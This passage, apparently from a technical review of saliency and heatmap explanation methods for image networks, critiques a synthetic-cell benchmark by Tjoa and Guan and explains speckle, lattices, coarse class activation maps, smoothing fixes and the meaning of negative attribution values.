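Each class appears on three types of background, and the program adds noise and varies the cell's position and angle. Because the program draws a cell part by part, it can produce the mask along with the picture. The mask gives 0.9 to the discriminative features, such as the coloured border of a rectangular cell, 0.4 to the rest of the cell, and 0 to the background. Some methods produce negative numbers, so two more values, −0.4 and −0.9, stand for evidence against the class. No mask contains them, because Tjoa and Guan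 drew nothing meant to count against a class.

The researchers drew 6,400 images for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for evaluation. They took three convolutional networks already trained on photographs (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet34) and trained them further on the cells. They then continued training each resulting base model five separate times, producing five copies of each network. On average, the AlexNet copies classified 98.0% of the evaluation images correctly, the VGG copies 98.6% and the ResNet copies 95.1%. Because the copies of a network share a starting point, they probably differ less than five independently trained networks would.

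(One detail is puzzling. Training stopped early if a copy got more than 96% of a random group of 200 validation images right. Tjoa and Guan report that only ResNet ever did, yet it came out as the least accurate of the three.)

The eight methods were the gradient map, input×gradient, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftSHAP, GradientSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Deconvnet. Tjoa and Guan left out Integrated Gradients because it was too inefficient with ResNet. Each heatmap explained the class the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct.

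### The five-band score

A mask with two levels needs a score that can tell them apart. Tjoa and Guan compute theirs as follows:

1. Add up the three colour channels at each pixel, keeping the signs.
2. Divide the map by its largest absolute value, so that all values lie between −1 and 1.
3. Pick two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and sort the pixels into five bands. Values above t₂ go into band 2, values between t₁ and t₂ into band 1, and values between −t₁ and t₁ into band 0. Bands −1 and −2 mirror the positive ones.
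4. Convert the mask in the same way (0.9 becomes 2, and 0.4 becomes 1) and compare the two pixel by pixel.

A pixel on the cell counts as a true positive only if the heatmap and the mask put it in the same band. For example, a pixel in the body of a cell, away from any discriminative feature, has a mask value of 0.4 and belongs in band 1. If the heatmap gives it 0.7 and the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5, it falls in band 2 and counts as an error, even though the heatmap correctly marks it as part of the cell.

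The comparison has five possible outcomes:

| Pixel | Heatmap | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Background | blank | true negative |
| Background | any mark | false positive |
| On the cell | correct band | true positive |
| On the cell | a mark in the wrong band | false positive |
| On the cell | blank | false negative and, as worded, also false positive |

The last row shows a flaw in the definitions. Tjoa and Guan count a pixel on the cell as a false positive whenever its band differs from the mask's. Band 0 differs from bands 1 and 2, so a missed pixel fits the definitions of both a false positive and a false negative. Read literally, the definitions give even a completely blank map of a cell false positives. Tjoa and Guan don't say whether their program counted missed pixels twice.

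From these counts come two numbers, precision and recall:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Precision normally measures how much of what the map marks is correct, and recall measures how much of the mask the map finds. With five bands, they behave differently. Suppose a cell has 100 pixels, of which 30 belong to the discriminative feature and 70 to the body, and compare two heatmaps that leave the background blank. The first marks the feature in band 2 and nothing else. The second puts the whole cell in band 2.

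| Heatmap | TP | FP | FN | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature only | 30 | 0 (or 70, if missed pixels count twice) | 70 | 0.3 | 1 (or 0.3) |
| Whole cell, all in band 2 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The first map marks exactly the part that identifies the class, but its recall is 0.3. The second doesn't distinguish that part from the rest of the cell, yet it has perfect recall because marks in the wrong band don't count as misses. In this study, a map therefore gets high recall mostly by leaving few pixels of the cell blank.

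A single pair of thresholds would treat values just above and just below either one very differently, so Tjoa and Guan repeat the calculation for 56 pairs, from 0.3 and 0.5 down to 0.025 and 0.225. They report both the average over all pairs and the best value for each image. The two thresholds are always 0.2 apart, so lowering them can turn a correct pixel into a wrong one. A body pixel with the value 0.24 is blank at 0.3 and 0.5, correct at 0.2 and 0.4, and wrong again at 0.025 and 0.225, where it falls into band 2. The pixel with the value 0.7 is wrong at all 56 pairs.

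The best values also somewhat overstate how well the maps perform. The program picks the best precision and the best recall separately, so they can come from different thresholds, and finding them requires the mask.

### Thin edges, empty interiors and lattices

Recall was low for most methods and networks, and none of the eight methods got much beyond a precision of 0.4. The pictures show why, since most of the maps are grainy, with many blank pixels between the marked ones, and most leave nearly the whole interior of the cell blank. They often mark only the edge of the cell's border, sometimes faintly, as Guided Grad-CAM does on VGG. The journal version adds a ninth method, mabCAM, which learns to draw the masks from examples.

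Some of this blankness could come from the scaling in step 2. If one pixel is 50 times as strong as all the others, scaling shrinks the others to 0.02, and even the loosest threshold puts them in the blank band. To counter this, Tjoa and Guan cut off all values beyond ±0.1 of the maximum before adding the channels, and used a different set of thresholds. The scores changed, mainly for AlexNet and VGG, but did not reliably improve, so a few extreme pixels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

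The gradient map on AlexNet had the highest average recall. It surrounds the relevant area with a wide halo of high values, which covers more of the cell than the other maps do, but also more background. Deconvnet had fairly high recall but low precision. Its recall was fairly high because its maps contain a regular lattice of spots all over the picture, and some of them happen to fall on the cell.

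Tjoa and Guan also plotted recall against the false positive rate, which is false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. A good method gains recall quickly while the false positive rate stays low, and by this standard Deconvnet looked best. They call this result misleading because Deconvnet's maps start with many false positives and the rate then changes quickly as the thresholds fall. Most of the other methods were in the region that usually indicates poor performance.

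Lattices also appeared on the images without a cell, both for Deconvnet and for other methods, such as input×gradient on ResNet. These heatmaps can be judged without fine scoring, because the images contain no object whose shape or position could explain a regular grid of spots.

DeepLIFT and DeepLiftSHAP often gave negative values to the discriminative features. Negative values are usually read as evidence against a class, which would make the bar that identifies a class evidence against it. Tjoa and Guan consider this reading inappropriate here, and judge from the pictures that both methods would have much better recall if the score used absolute values. DeepLiftSHAP's maps were similar to DeepLIFT's on VGG and ResNet, and on AlexNet it removed some stray background marks.

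DeepLIFT filtered out much of the background in the cell images, doing better than earlier work suggested. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had reported in 2018 that DeepLIFT and some related methods reproduce a large part of the input image. Tjoa and Guan suggest that a method's behaviour may depend on the dataset.

Heatmaps can also vary within one class. VGG correctly classified two cells with eight tails, but DeepLIFT's maps for them differed in shape and quality. Tjoa and Guan speculate that the background distorted one of the maps, but they did not test this.

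ResNet and the other networks made few errors, and for most of those errors nobody could tell what the regions marked in the heatmaps meant. In one clear case, a network mistook a cell with a plus sign for a cell with one tail, and DeepLIFT marked a part of the cell that does look like a tail. A map like this would help a developer, but similar errors did not produce similar maps.

### Depth or image size?

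The maps differed as much between the three networks as between the methods. AlexNet's maps were the densest, VGG's were sparser, and ResNet's were the sparsest, with very low average scores. The maps became sparser as network depth increased, which suggested that deeper networks respond more to edges and less to the interiors of objects.

To test whether depth lowers precision and recall, Tjoa and Guan added between one and eight convolution layers to AlexNet, trained each version and scored its heatmaps. They found no noticeable trend in either measure. This is evidence against depth alone being the cause, but ResNet also differs from AlexNet in other ways. For instance, it has connections that skip over layers, which the modified AlexNets presumably lacked.

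Image size could also explain ResNet's low recall. ResNet received images of 512 by 512 pixels, which have more than five times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 images that AlexNet and VGG received. The plan had been to use the larger size for all of them, but AlexNet and VGG ran too inefficiently at that size on the available graphics card.

Image size matters a great deal for a method that marks only edges. Suppose a heatmap marks a ring two pixels wide just inside the edge of a circular cell. If the cell has a radius of 50 pixels in the small image, the ring covers 7.8% of it. In the large image the same cell has a radius of about 114 pixels, and a ring of the same width covers only 3.5%. The share of the cell that the heatmap marks would fall by more than half with no change in how the network works. This would distort the comparison even if the edge marks didn't keep exactly the same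 width.

Tjoa and Guan name input size and depth as possible reasons for the sparse maps. Since they never ran the networks at the same input size, the scores can't show that ResNet is harder to explain than AlexNet. Comparisons between methods on the same network don't have this problem.

### Signs and colour channels

Comparisons between methods have a different problem. Tjoa and Guan computed all their heatmaps with Captum, and Captum's documentation and source code show that its Saliency function returns absolute values of the derivatives unless the user switches this off. The article doesn't mention the setting, but it reports that the gradient map was positive in all three colour channels, even for a cell with an almost purely red border. The default would produce this result, so Tjoa and Guan probably used it.

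If they did, the gradient map had an advantage in the comparison. None of its pixels could fall into a negative band, whereas the other methods lost true positives whenever they gave a discriminative feature a negative value. The gradient map's channels also could not cancel each other out when the program added them.

Adding signed channels is especially harmful for the three rectangular classes, which differ only in the colour of the border. To recognise a red border, a network has to respond to red in one direction and to green or blue in the other. Consider a unit that computes

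red − ½·green − ½·blue

The red border has a colour of about (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the unit's output is 0.7. Different methods give different results for a pixel on this border:

| Method | Red | Green | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with signs | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Input×gradient | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.7 |

The signed gradient cancels to zero on the feature that the unit detects. If this unit fed the class score directly with a weight of 1, Guided Backpropagation would give the same three signed numbers and also leave the border blank. Input×gradient avoids this problem because its three values are parts of one output, and their sum is the pixel's total contribution.

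Tjoa and Guan saw a pattern of this kind in the real maps. For a cell with a red border, Guided Grad-CAM gave negative values to the green and blue channels, which makes sense as long as the channels stay separate. They concede that adding the channels may have hurt Guided Grad-CAM's scores. They added them anyway because the prevailing view is that positive and negative values are contributions for and against the class. They also say that poor results would serve one of the paper's aims, to show that "standard" heatmaps may not perform well.

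However, other ways of handling the channels are equally standard. Xplique, another software library for explanation methods, keeps the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Captum's *attribution algorithms*, an overview of the library's methods, also describes the absolute value of the derivative as a measure of importance. A fairer test would score every method with and without signs. Until someone does this, we can't credit the derivative itself for the gradient map's lead in recall. This caveat doesn't apply to the halo, because removing the sign of a derivative doesn't change where the derivative is large.

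### What the masks take for granted

The masks also reflect judgements about what an explanation should be. Tjoa and Guan designed them to match human intuition, and they admit that there may be no single unambiguous way to define them. They read their results as evidence that heatmaps don't necessarily agree with what people mean by an explanation, which is a weaker claim than that the heatmaps misdescribe the networks.

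The mask for the plain circular cell gives 0.9 to the border and 0.4 to the interior. The border distinguishes this cell from a rectangular one, but only its empty middle distinguishes it from the circular cells with a bar or a plus sign. A network could reasonably check the middle for a bar, and a correct heatmap might then give the middle a high value such as 0.7, which the five-band score counts as an error. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem with their tetrominoes by including in the mask the places where a shape could have been.

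For the class without a cell, the only evidence is the absence of any object. The masks for these images are blank, so anything a heatmap highlights is a false positive. Even a blank heatmap gets a precision and recall of zero under the formulas, because it has no true positives. These images make up about a tenth of the evaluation set. If the averages include them, as the article's formula indicates, a flawless method would score only about 0.9.

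The cell masks were defined without looking at the model, like the benchmarks for tabular data that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise. The background is a minor worry, because every class appears on all three background types, much as in the *Where's Waldo?* images of Domeniconi and colleagues. The cell interior is a bigger worry, because the border alone identifies a rectangular cell, but a heatmap must also mark the interior to match the mask.

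The low recall comes from heatmaps that leave the object's interior empty, which is a failure if the user wants to see the whole object but correct if the network used only the border.

### The recommendations

Tjoa and Guan's advice is cautious, and most of it concerns the choice of method:

- To locate an object when false positives don't matter, use the gradient map, which had its highest recall on AlexNet.
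- If only the edges of features are needed, input×gradient, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftSHAP on VGG or ResNet are reasonable choices. On AlexNet, the same methods go beyond the edges in an inconsistent way.
- Compared with the gradient map, these three may be more useful for small features that are hard to see, as in medical images.
- No method earned a strong recommendation for detecting colour.
- Everyone involved in an application should first agree on what counts as an explanation, including whether marking the whole object is enough.

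They also call for research into negative values, without which they think DeepLIFT and DeepLiftSHAP "may be completely incomprehensible". Anyone who replaces negative values with their absolute values should run an experiment to show the effect.

The first recommendation is safe for someone who uses Captum's default settings, which are probably what Tjoa and Guan tested. They call the gradient map the most "conservative" method, which is confusing because they also say it marks too many pixels around the object. They did not score DeepLIFT with absolute values, so the recommendation is not a reason to prefer the gradient map to it.

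The advice on edges matches what the pictures show for VGG and ResNet, but whether it extends to small features in medical images is much less certain. Five-band precision and recall combine the discriminative features with the body of the cell, so a method that marked every tail and bar perfectly could still score badly. A separate score for the 0.9 regions would test the advice directly, but Tjoa and Guan don't report one.

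## How finely can a heatmap locate a feature?

The grainy maps, thin outlines and lattices that Tjoa and Guan saw on their cells also appear on ordinary photographs whenever a method traces the score back to individual pixels. Class activation maps are smooth, but on a typical network they cannot locate a feature more precisely than a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Both faults come largely from the architecture of image networks, so they are fairly predictable, and researchers have tried several fixes.

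### Why pixel-level maps are broken up

Some of the graininess comes from the network's depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) isolated this effect in networks that take in one number and return one number, with random weights and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative varied like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input barely helped predict the derivative at the next.

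The reason is a matter of counting. The derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and otherwise contributes nothing. Suppose each input activates half the units in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Of all the paths through L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L is then active for one input and (1/4)^L for both. With random weights, only the shared paths make the two derivatives alike, so their correlation is

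(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1/2^L

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Balduzzi and colleagues call this shattering. It is much weaker in ResNets, whose skip connections carry a signal past some of the layers. With batch normalisation, a step that re-centres and rescales the values inside the network, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L, and the theory puts it at about 0.1 for a ResNet of 100 layers.

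These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The results also compare derivatives at different inputs, while a heatmap shows the derivatives for different pixels at a single input. The two comparisons are related in a convolutional network because its score stays roughly the same when the whole picture moves by one pixel. The derivative for a pixel is then roughly equal to the derivative for its left-hand neighbour after the picture moves one pixel to the left. If such a small move changes each pixel's derivative sharply, neighbouring pixels in one heatmap will also have very different derivatives. But a picture and its shifted copy probably share far more than a quarter of their active units, so 1/2^L exaggerates the difference. Shattering is a plausible cause of speckle, especially in deep networks without skip connections,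 but we can't use the formula to work out how much of the speckle in a trained classifier it causes.

A network can also leave gaps in a heatmap simply because its filters look for edges. Take a row of eight pixels with a bright bar in the middle. For each pair of neighbours, one unit responds if the right pixel is clearly brighter than the left, and another responds in the opposite case:

ReLU(right − left − 0.5) and ReLU(left − right − 0.5)

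The score S is the sum of all these outputs. Each end of the bar contributes 0.5, so S = 1.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Input×gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pixels 4 and 5 get zero because they match their neighbours, and a small change to them would not bring any unit over its threshold. Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives 0.5 to each end and also gives the middle zero, because the middle stays uniform at every brightness between the reference and the image. All three maps are correct about this detector, but they mark only the two ends of the bar. If the bar were 100 pixels long, they would still mark only two pixels, or 2% of it.

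Real networks have many kinds of filter, and their deeper layers can recognise a whole object. But the early layers respond mainly to edges and textures, and any signal from the deeper layers has to pass back through the early ones to reach the pixels.

The lattices have a different origin, which is the way networks shrink their feature maps from stage to stage. They often do this by moving a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Smooth Deep Saliency*. They apply a 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16×16 image in which every pixel is 1. With a stride of 2 the windows don't overlap, so each pixel meets exactly one weight. The derivative of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels of every 2×2 block and −1 for the fourth, which makes the gradient map a regular lattice even though the image is uniform.

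Other filter sizes have the same problem to different degrees. With a 3×3 filter and a stride of 2, a pixel falls into one, two or four windows depending on its position. The extreme case is a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2, which occurs in common ResNets. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a filter passes gradient to only one pixel in four, on a fixed grid.

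Max-pooling, another way to shrink a feature map, keeps only the largest value in each small window. When the gradient passes back through the layer, the position of that value receives the whole signal and the others receive none. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a gradient consists of rapid changes from pixel to pixel. In a ResNet50, the amount jumped at each max-pooling layer, and an untrained copy showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads the signal evenly over the window, clearly changed the result. The pattern therefore seems to come from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned, which would also explain why Tjoa and Guan saw lattices on images without a cell.

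### Why class activation maps are coarse

A class activation map avoids most of this by stopping at a late layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes late layers as likely the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last layer of many networks is a 7 by 7 grid, so each value in the grid stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

Interpolation hides the blocks but adds no information. Suppose a network recognises a class by a mark of 8 by 8 pixels in the centre of one block, and the class activation map is as good as it can be, with its entire value in that block. Bilinear interpolation spreads this value into a peak that falls to zero 32 pixels away on every side. Only 5.5% of the total then falls on the mark, which gives a mass accuracy of 0.055.

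Even a block's position is partly an assumption. A unit in a late layer usually receives signals from well beyond its own 32 by 32 pixels, so the evidence that makes a block bright may lie in the block next to it. Researchers generally accept the assumption because convolution layers roughly preserve the picture's layout.

### Marks in places the score did not use

A coarse map could still be right about which blocks mattered, but Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee even this, as its mark on the disconnected butterfly showed. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced such errors to the averaging of the gradient. Suppose the last layer has one feature map with four positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of the four values:

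| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the score (= gradient) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 1 × 4 = 4, and it comes entirely from the top left. Grad-CAM averages the four weights, which gives 1, and multiplies the whole feature map by this average. The resulting heatmap is brightest at the top right, which has no influence on the score. If the weight there were −1, the average would be 0.75 and the top right would still be brightest, at 2.25, even though it lowered the score by 3.

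HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies position by position:

H = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aₖ) ⊙ Aₖ

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and ⊙ means multiplication of matching entries. Draelos and Carin prove that this is exact for one type of network. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution layer, the score is

S = Σₖ Σₚ wₖₚ Aₖₚ + b

with a weight for every feature map k and position p. The derivative of S with respect to Aₖₚ is just wₖₚ, so the HiResCAM value at position p is the sum of the terms that this position adds to the score. The values over all positions add up to S − b.

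The proof applies only at the last convolution layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. AlexNet and VGG in their usual form have three, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee there. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each feature map over all positions before the final layer. This gives every position the same weight, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing and the two methods give identical maps. HiResCAM also has the same number of cells as Grad-CAM when both use the same layer, and the proof does not extend to the individual pixels beneath a cell.

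To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging. They measured the distance between each map and the actual terms of the score for 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, while HiResCAM's was always zero, as the proof guarantees. In their chest scan examples of two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scan, marked the lungs.

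People may well prefer the map that is less accurate about which places the network used. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps. For most kinds of object, the workers judged Grad-CAM's marks to be larger, rounder and better focused on the object. Grad-CAM also matched outlines of the objects slightly better, with an overall intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant. It happened to cover more of the object because it spread its marks beyond the places the network used.

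### Smoothing

Averaging the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, can reduce jitter in the derivative, but it can't remove a lattice that sits on the same pixels in every copy. Muzellec and colleagues scored plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad on a ResNet50 by adding and removing pixels in order of their heatmap values. A map scores high if the class probability rises quickly when its top pixels are restored to a blank image and falls quickly when they are removed from the original. The plain gradient map scored 0.18 and SmoothGrad scored 0.23. For 100 images, the gradient map took 0.8 seconds and SmoothGrad took 47 seconds.

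Averaging neighbouring pixels of the finished map is much cheaper, and it does remove lattices, but it can move marks to places where the network found nothing. The bar from earlier shows how. If each pixel's value becomes the mean of itself and its two neighbours, the maps change to

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, averaged | −⅓ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | −⅓ |
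| Input×gradient, averaged | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |

In the gradient, the positive and negative values at each edge cancel, which leaves a mark in the middle, where the detector doesn't respond. The averaged input×gradient resembles the bar, one pixel too wide on each side, but the averaging is what fills in the middle. It would also fill in the middle between two separate dots at pixels 3 and 6.

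Rao and colleagues applied this kind of smoothing to Integrated Gradients and input×gradient, using a Gaussian window up to 257 pixels wide on their grids of four photographs. On VGG19, both methods became more accurate as the window grew. With the widest window, Integrated Gradients did better than Grad-CAM, even though it traces the score through the whole network and Grad-CAM only through its final layers. The rank correlation between these two methods' scores also rose from 0.3 to 0.78, meaning they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids.

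The gain is real, but it concerns coarse location. The grids are 448 pixels wide, and a map gets full marks for putting its positive values in the correct quarter. The widest window has a standard deviation of 64 pixels, so it turns a single marked pixel into a blob about 150 pixels across at half its height. Anyone who needs the border of a mole has lost it by then. (In the tests with disconnected photographs, smoothing also pushed some of the values over the border into cells that could not have affected the score.)

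Smoothing also did not help input×gradient on ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, because it centres values on zero, which makes their sign more or less arbitrary, and input×gradient multiplies by that sign. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, the benefit of smoothing disappeared there too. Smoothing still improved Integrated Gradients on the ResNet.

Muzellec and colleagues smooth at an earlier point and choose the amount by experiment. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad swells to pixel-by-pixel flicker. Their method, FORGrad, removes all waves above a cut-off frequency from the gradient before the rest of the explanation method runs. They look for the best cut-off for each combination of network and method on 1,280 photographs, then test it on 1,280 others. The scores on a ResNet50 were:

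| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Input×gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not filtered |

SmoothGrad gained the most, which fits the idea that averaging over noisy copies does not remove the lattice. Two other methods that use the variance or the squares of the gradients over noisy copies already scored 0.36 and did not improve. The effect was weaker on a vision transformer, where Muzellec and colleagues think something other than pooling may be involved.

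They regard the fine waves as noise. The gradient should predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly, so they tested whether it still did after they filtered out the waves. The filtered gradient predicted the change almost as well as the original, and much better than a gradient of zeros or one with its pixels shuffled. This supports their view, but the result must depend on how the image is changed. If the change is smooth, the fine waves cancel out in the calculation, so removing them could not make the prediction worse.

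The cut-off is harder to defend when the goal is fine detail. For input×gradient the best value was 10 cycles per image, which leaves no wave shorter than about 22 pixels. A heatmap with this limit is not much finer than a 7 by 7 grid. The scoring method may also have favoured a low cut-off. Removing scattered pixels leaves most of an object visible, while removing a patch removes a whole part, so a map made of patches has an advantage even if the network did not use every pixel in them. A different measure, which correlates a map's values with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed after filtering. But Muzellec and colleagues found that this measure gives higher scores to maps with fine detail even when the maps are random, so it can't settle the question either.

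### Using the layers in between

Layers between the input and the last layer have maps of intermediate size. An early stage of a typical network has a 56 by 56 grid, with one value for every 4 by 4 block of pixels. Herdt and colleagues compute heatmaps at these intermediate layers and try to remove the lattice at its source. Their simplest fix changes only the backward pass. At each layer with a stride of 2, it shifts the gradient by zero or one pixel in each direction and averages the four versions. In the example with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, every pixel gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the lattice disappears.

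A more complex fix replaces these layers with smoother ones trained to give the same outputs. The new network classifies almost as well as the original (73.12% accuracy, compared with 73.29% for the original ResNet34), but it is, strictly speaking, a different network. A third version, which averages shifted copies in the forward pass, gave the smoothest maps but reduced accuracy to 53.25%.

The results suggest that the lattice isn't entirely an artefact. With DeepLIFT on three networks, the trained replacement raised the insertion score by 2.1%, which is an improvement, but it also raised the deletion score by 11.8%, and lower is better for deletion. The simple repair raised insertion by 0.8% and deletion by 16.2%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network depends more on some pixels than on others because of how its filters skip across the image. In that case, the lattice describes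 the network accurately, though unhelpfully, and a smooth map is easier to read because it omits real differences in how much the network depends on each pixel.

Their examples from tissue slides make the best case for intermediate layers. For a network that outlines tumours, the map at the pixels showed edges and noise. The map at the last convolution layer covered the whole tumour, as the network's own output already did. With the lattice removed, the map at the first intermediate stage showed individual cell nuclei, and those at the next stages showed larger structures formed by the nuclei. These pictures were selected and have no known answer to check the maps against, and the method assumes that each unit in these layers describes the part of the image directly beneath it. In the numerical tests, though, an intermediate layer scored best in six of eight comparisons.

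### Combining fine and coarse maps

Guided Grad-CAM was the first attempt to get both detail and a connection to the class. It keeps only the Guided Backpropagation lines that fall inside the bright region of the coarse map. The region depends on the class, but Guided Backpropagation produces much the same lines whatever class it explains, and their sharpness comes largely from edges in the image. If the region contains a dog and part of a fence, the fence can come out as sharply as the dog, so the sharpness can't show which detail inside the region mattered.

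LayerCAM works with intermediate layers instead. Like HiResCAM, it gives every position in a feature map its own weight, but it first sets all negative gradients to zero, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows by putting the two formulas side by side:

H = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ) ⊙ Aₖ )

LayerCAM does not average over positions, so it avoids Grad-CAM's error with two photographs of the same class. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, it did not mark the photograph that was disconnected from the score. However, it ignores evidence against the class. Suppose that at one position, one feature map adds 4 to the score and another subtracts 3, while at a second position, the only contribution is 2. HiResCAM gives these positions values of 1 and 2, but LayerCAM gives them 4 and 2, which reverses their order.

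Maps from early layers also remain noisy, with marks on edges all over the picture. *Poly-CAM* (2022) tries to avoid the noise by combining several layers without using gradients at all. RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps the gradients and uses the deep layers as a filter. It computes a class activation map at a chosen early layer and at each selected deeper layer, stretches them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

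H = H₁ × H₂ × … × H_N

A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. Suppose the early map gives 0.8 to both a bird's outline and a twig in the background, and the deep map gives 0.9 to the bird's region and 0.1 to the twig's. The product is 0.72 for the outline and 0.08 for the twig. But if the early map gives 0.1 to the bird's plain breast, the product there is 0.09, so interiors that are empty in an edge-based map stay empty. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover anything the original maps missed.

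The RefineCAM study tested the method with 1,000 photographs, four networks and five ways of making the underlying maps. The table gives the early-layer map's score before and after refinement on ARCC, the study's composite metric.

| Underlying method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
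| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM and ShapleyCAM differ from Grad-CAM mainly in how they weight the feature maps. Refinement raised the score in 13 of the 20 cases. It lowered the score for Guided Grad-CAM on every network, and for four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny, the only transformer. A few of the gains are too small to matter, and the best score on VGG11, 0.54, came from DeepLIFT without refinement.

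The choice of metric also helps RefineCAM. Multiplying several numbers below 1 makes most of a map very dark, which improves the compactness term in ARCC. In the RefineCAM paper, when Domeniconi and colleagues replaced the plain product with the geometric mean, ARCC fell from 0.63 to 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ and from 0.74 to 0.70 for LayerCAM. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so it ranks the pixels in the same order and gets the same ROAD score. The product's higher ARCC must therefore come from the other two parts of the metric, compactness and coherency.

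The refined maps contain finer detail than a 7 by 7 grid, but it is less clear whether that detail is correct. The table compares them with unrefined maps from the same early layer, which nobody recommends using, rather than with the usual map from the last layer. The scores also come from photographs without masks. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes in their *Where's Waldo?* images to challenge blurry maps, but they did not report how well RefineCAM's maps match those shapes.

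## What do zero and negative values in a heatmap mean?

Fine resolution doesn't help a reader who misunderstands a heatmap's values. These can be zero or negative even at pixels the network relied on. Tjoa and Guan saw DeepLIFT assign such values to the parts that identify their cells. Such a value isn't always an error, because a contribution is measured against some alternative, and the reader may assume a different alternative from the one built into the method.

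### What the scores add up to

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value satisfy completeness, which other authors call "summation to delta" or "local accuracy":

Σᵢ Aᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

Here Aᵢ is pixel i's value in the heatmap, x is the image and x′ is the reference input. A negative Aᵢ means that, according to the method's way of dividing the total, changing the pixel from its reference value to its actual value lowered the score. A zero can mean that the change had no effect or that the pixel already had its reference value.

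*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of zero by splitting Integrated Gradients into two factors: the pixel's distance from the reference and the gradient accumulated along the path between them. If the distance is zero, the heatmap can't show whether the pixel matters. If only the gradient is zero, the network didn't respond to the pixel along that path.

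Completeness constrains only the sum of a heatmap's values. Adding 5 to one pixel's value and subtracting 5 from another's leaves that sum unchanged, so a heatmap can satisfy completeness and still be wrong about every pixel.

In a gradient map, by contrast, a negative value means that making the pixel slightly brighter would lower the score. A network that correctly recognises a dark mole should therefore give the mole's pixels negative values.

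### Why a black pixel can get zero

Take a single pixel x that runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a detector of darkness:

S = 1 − x

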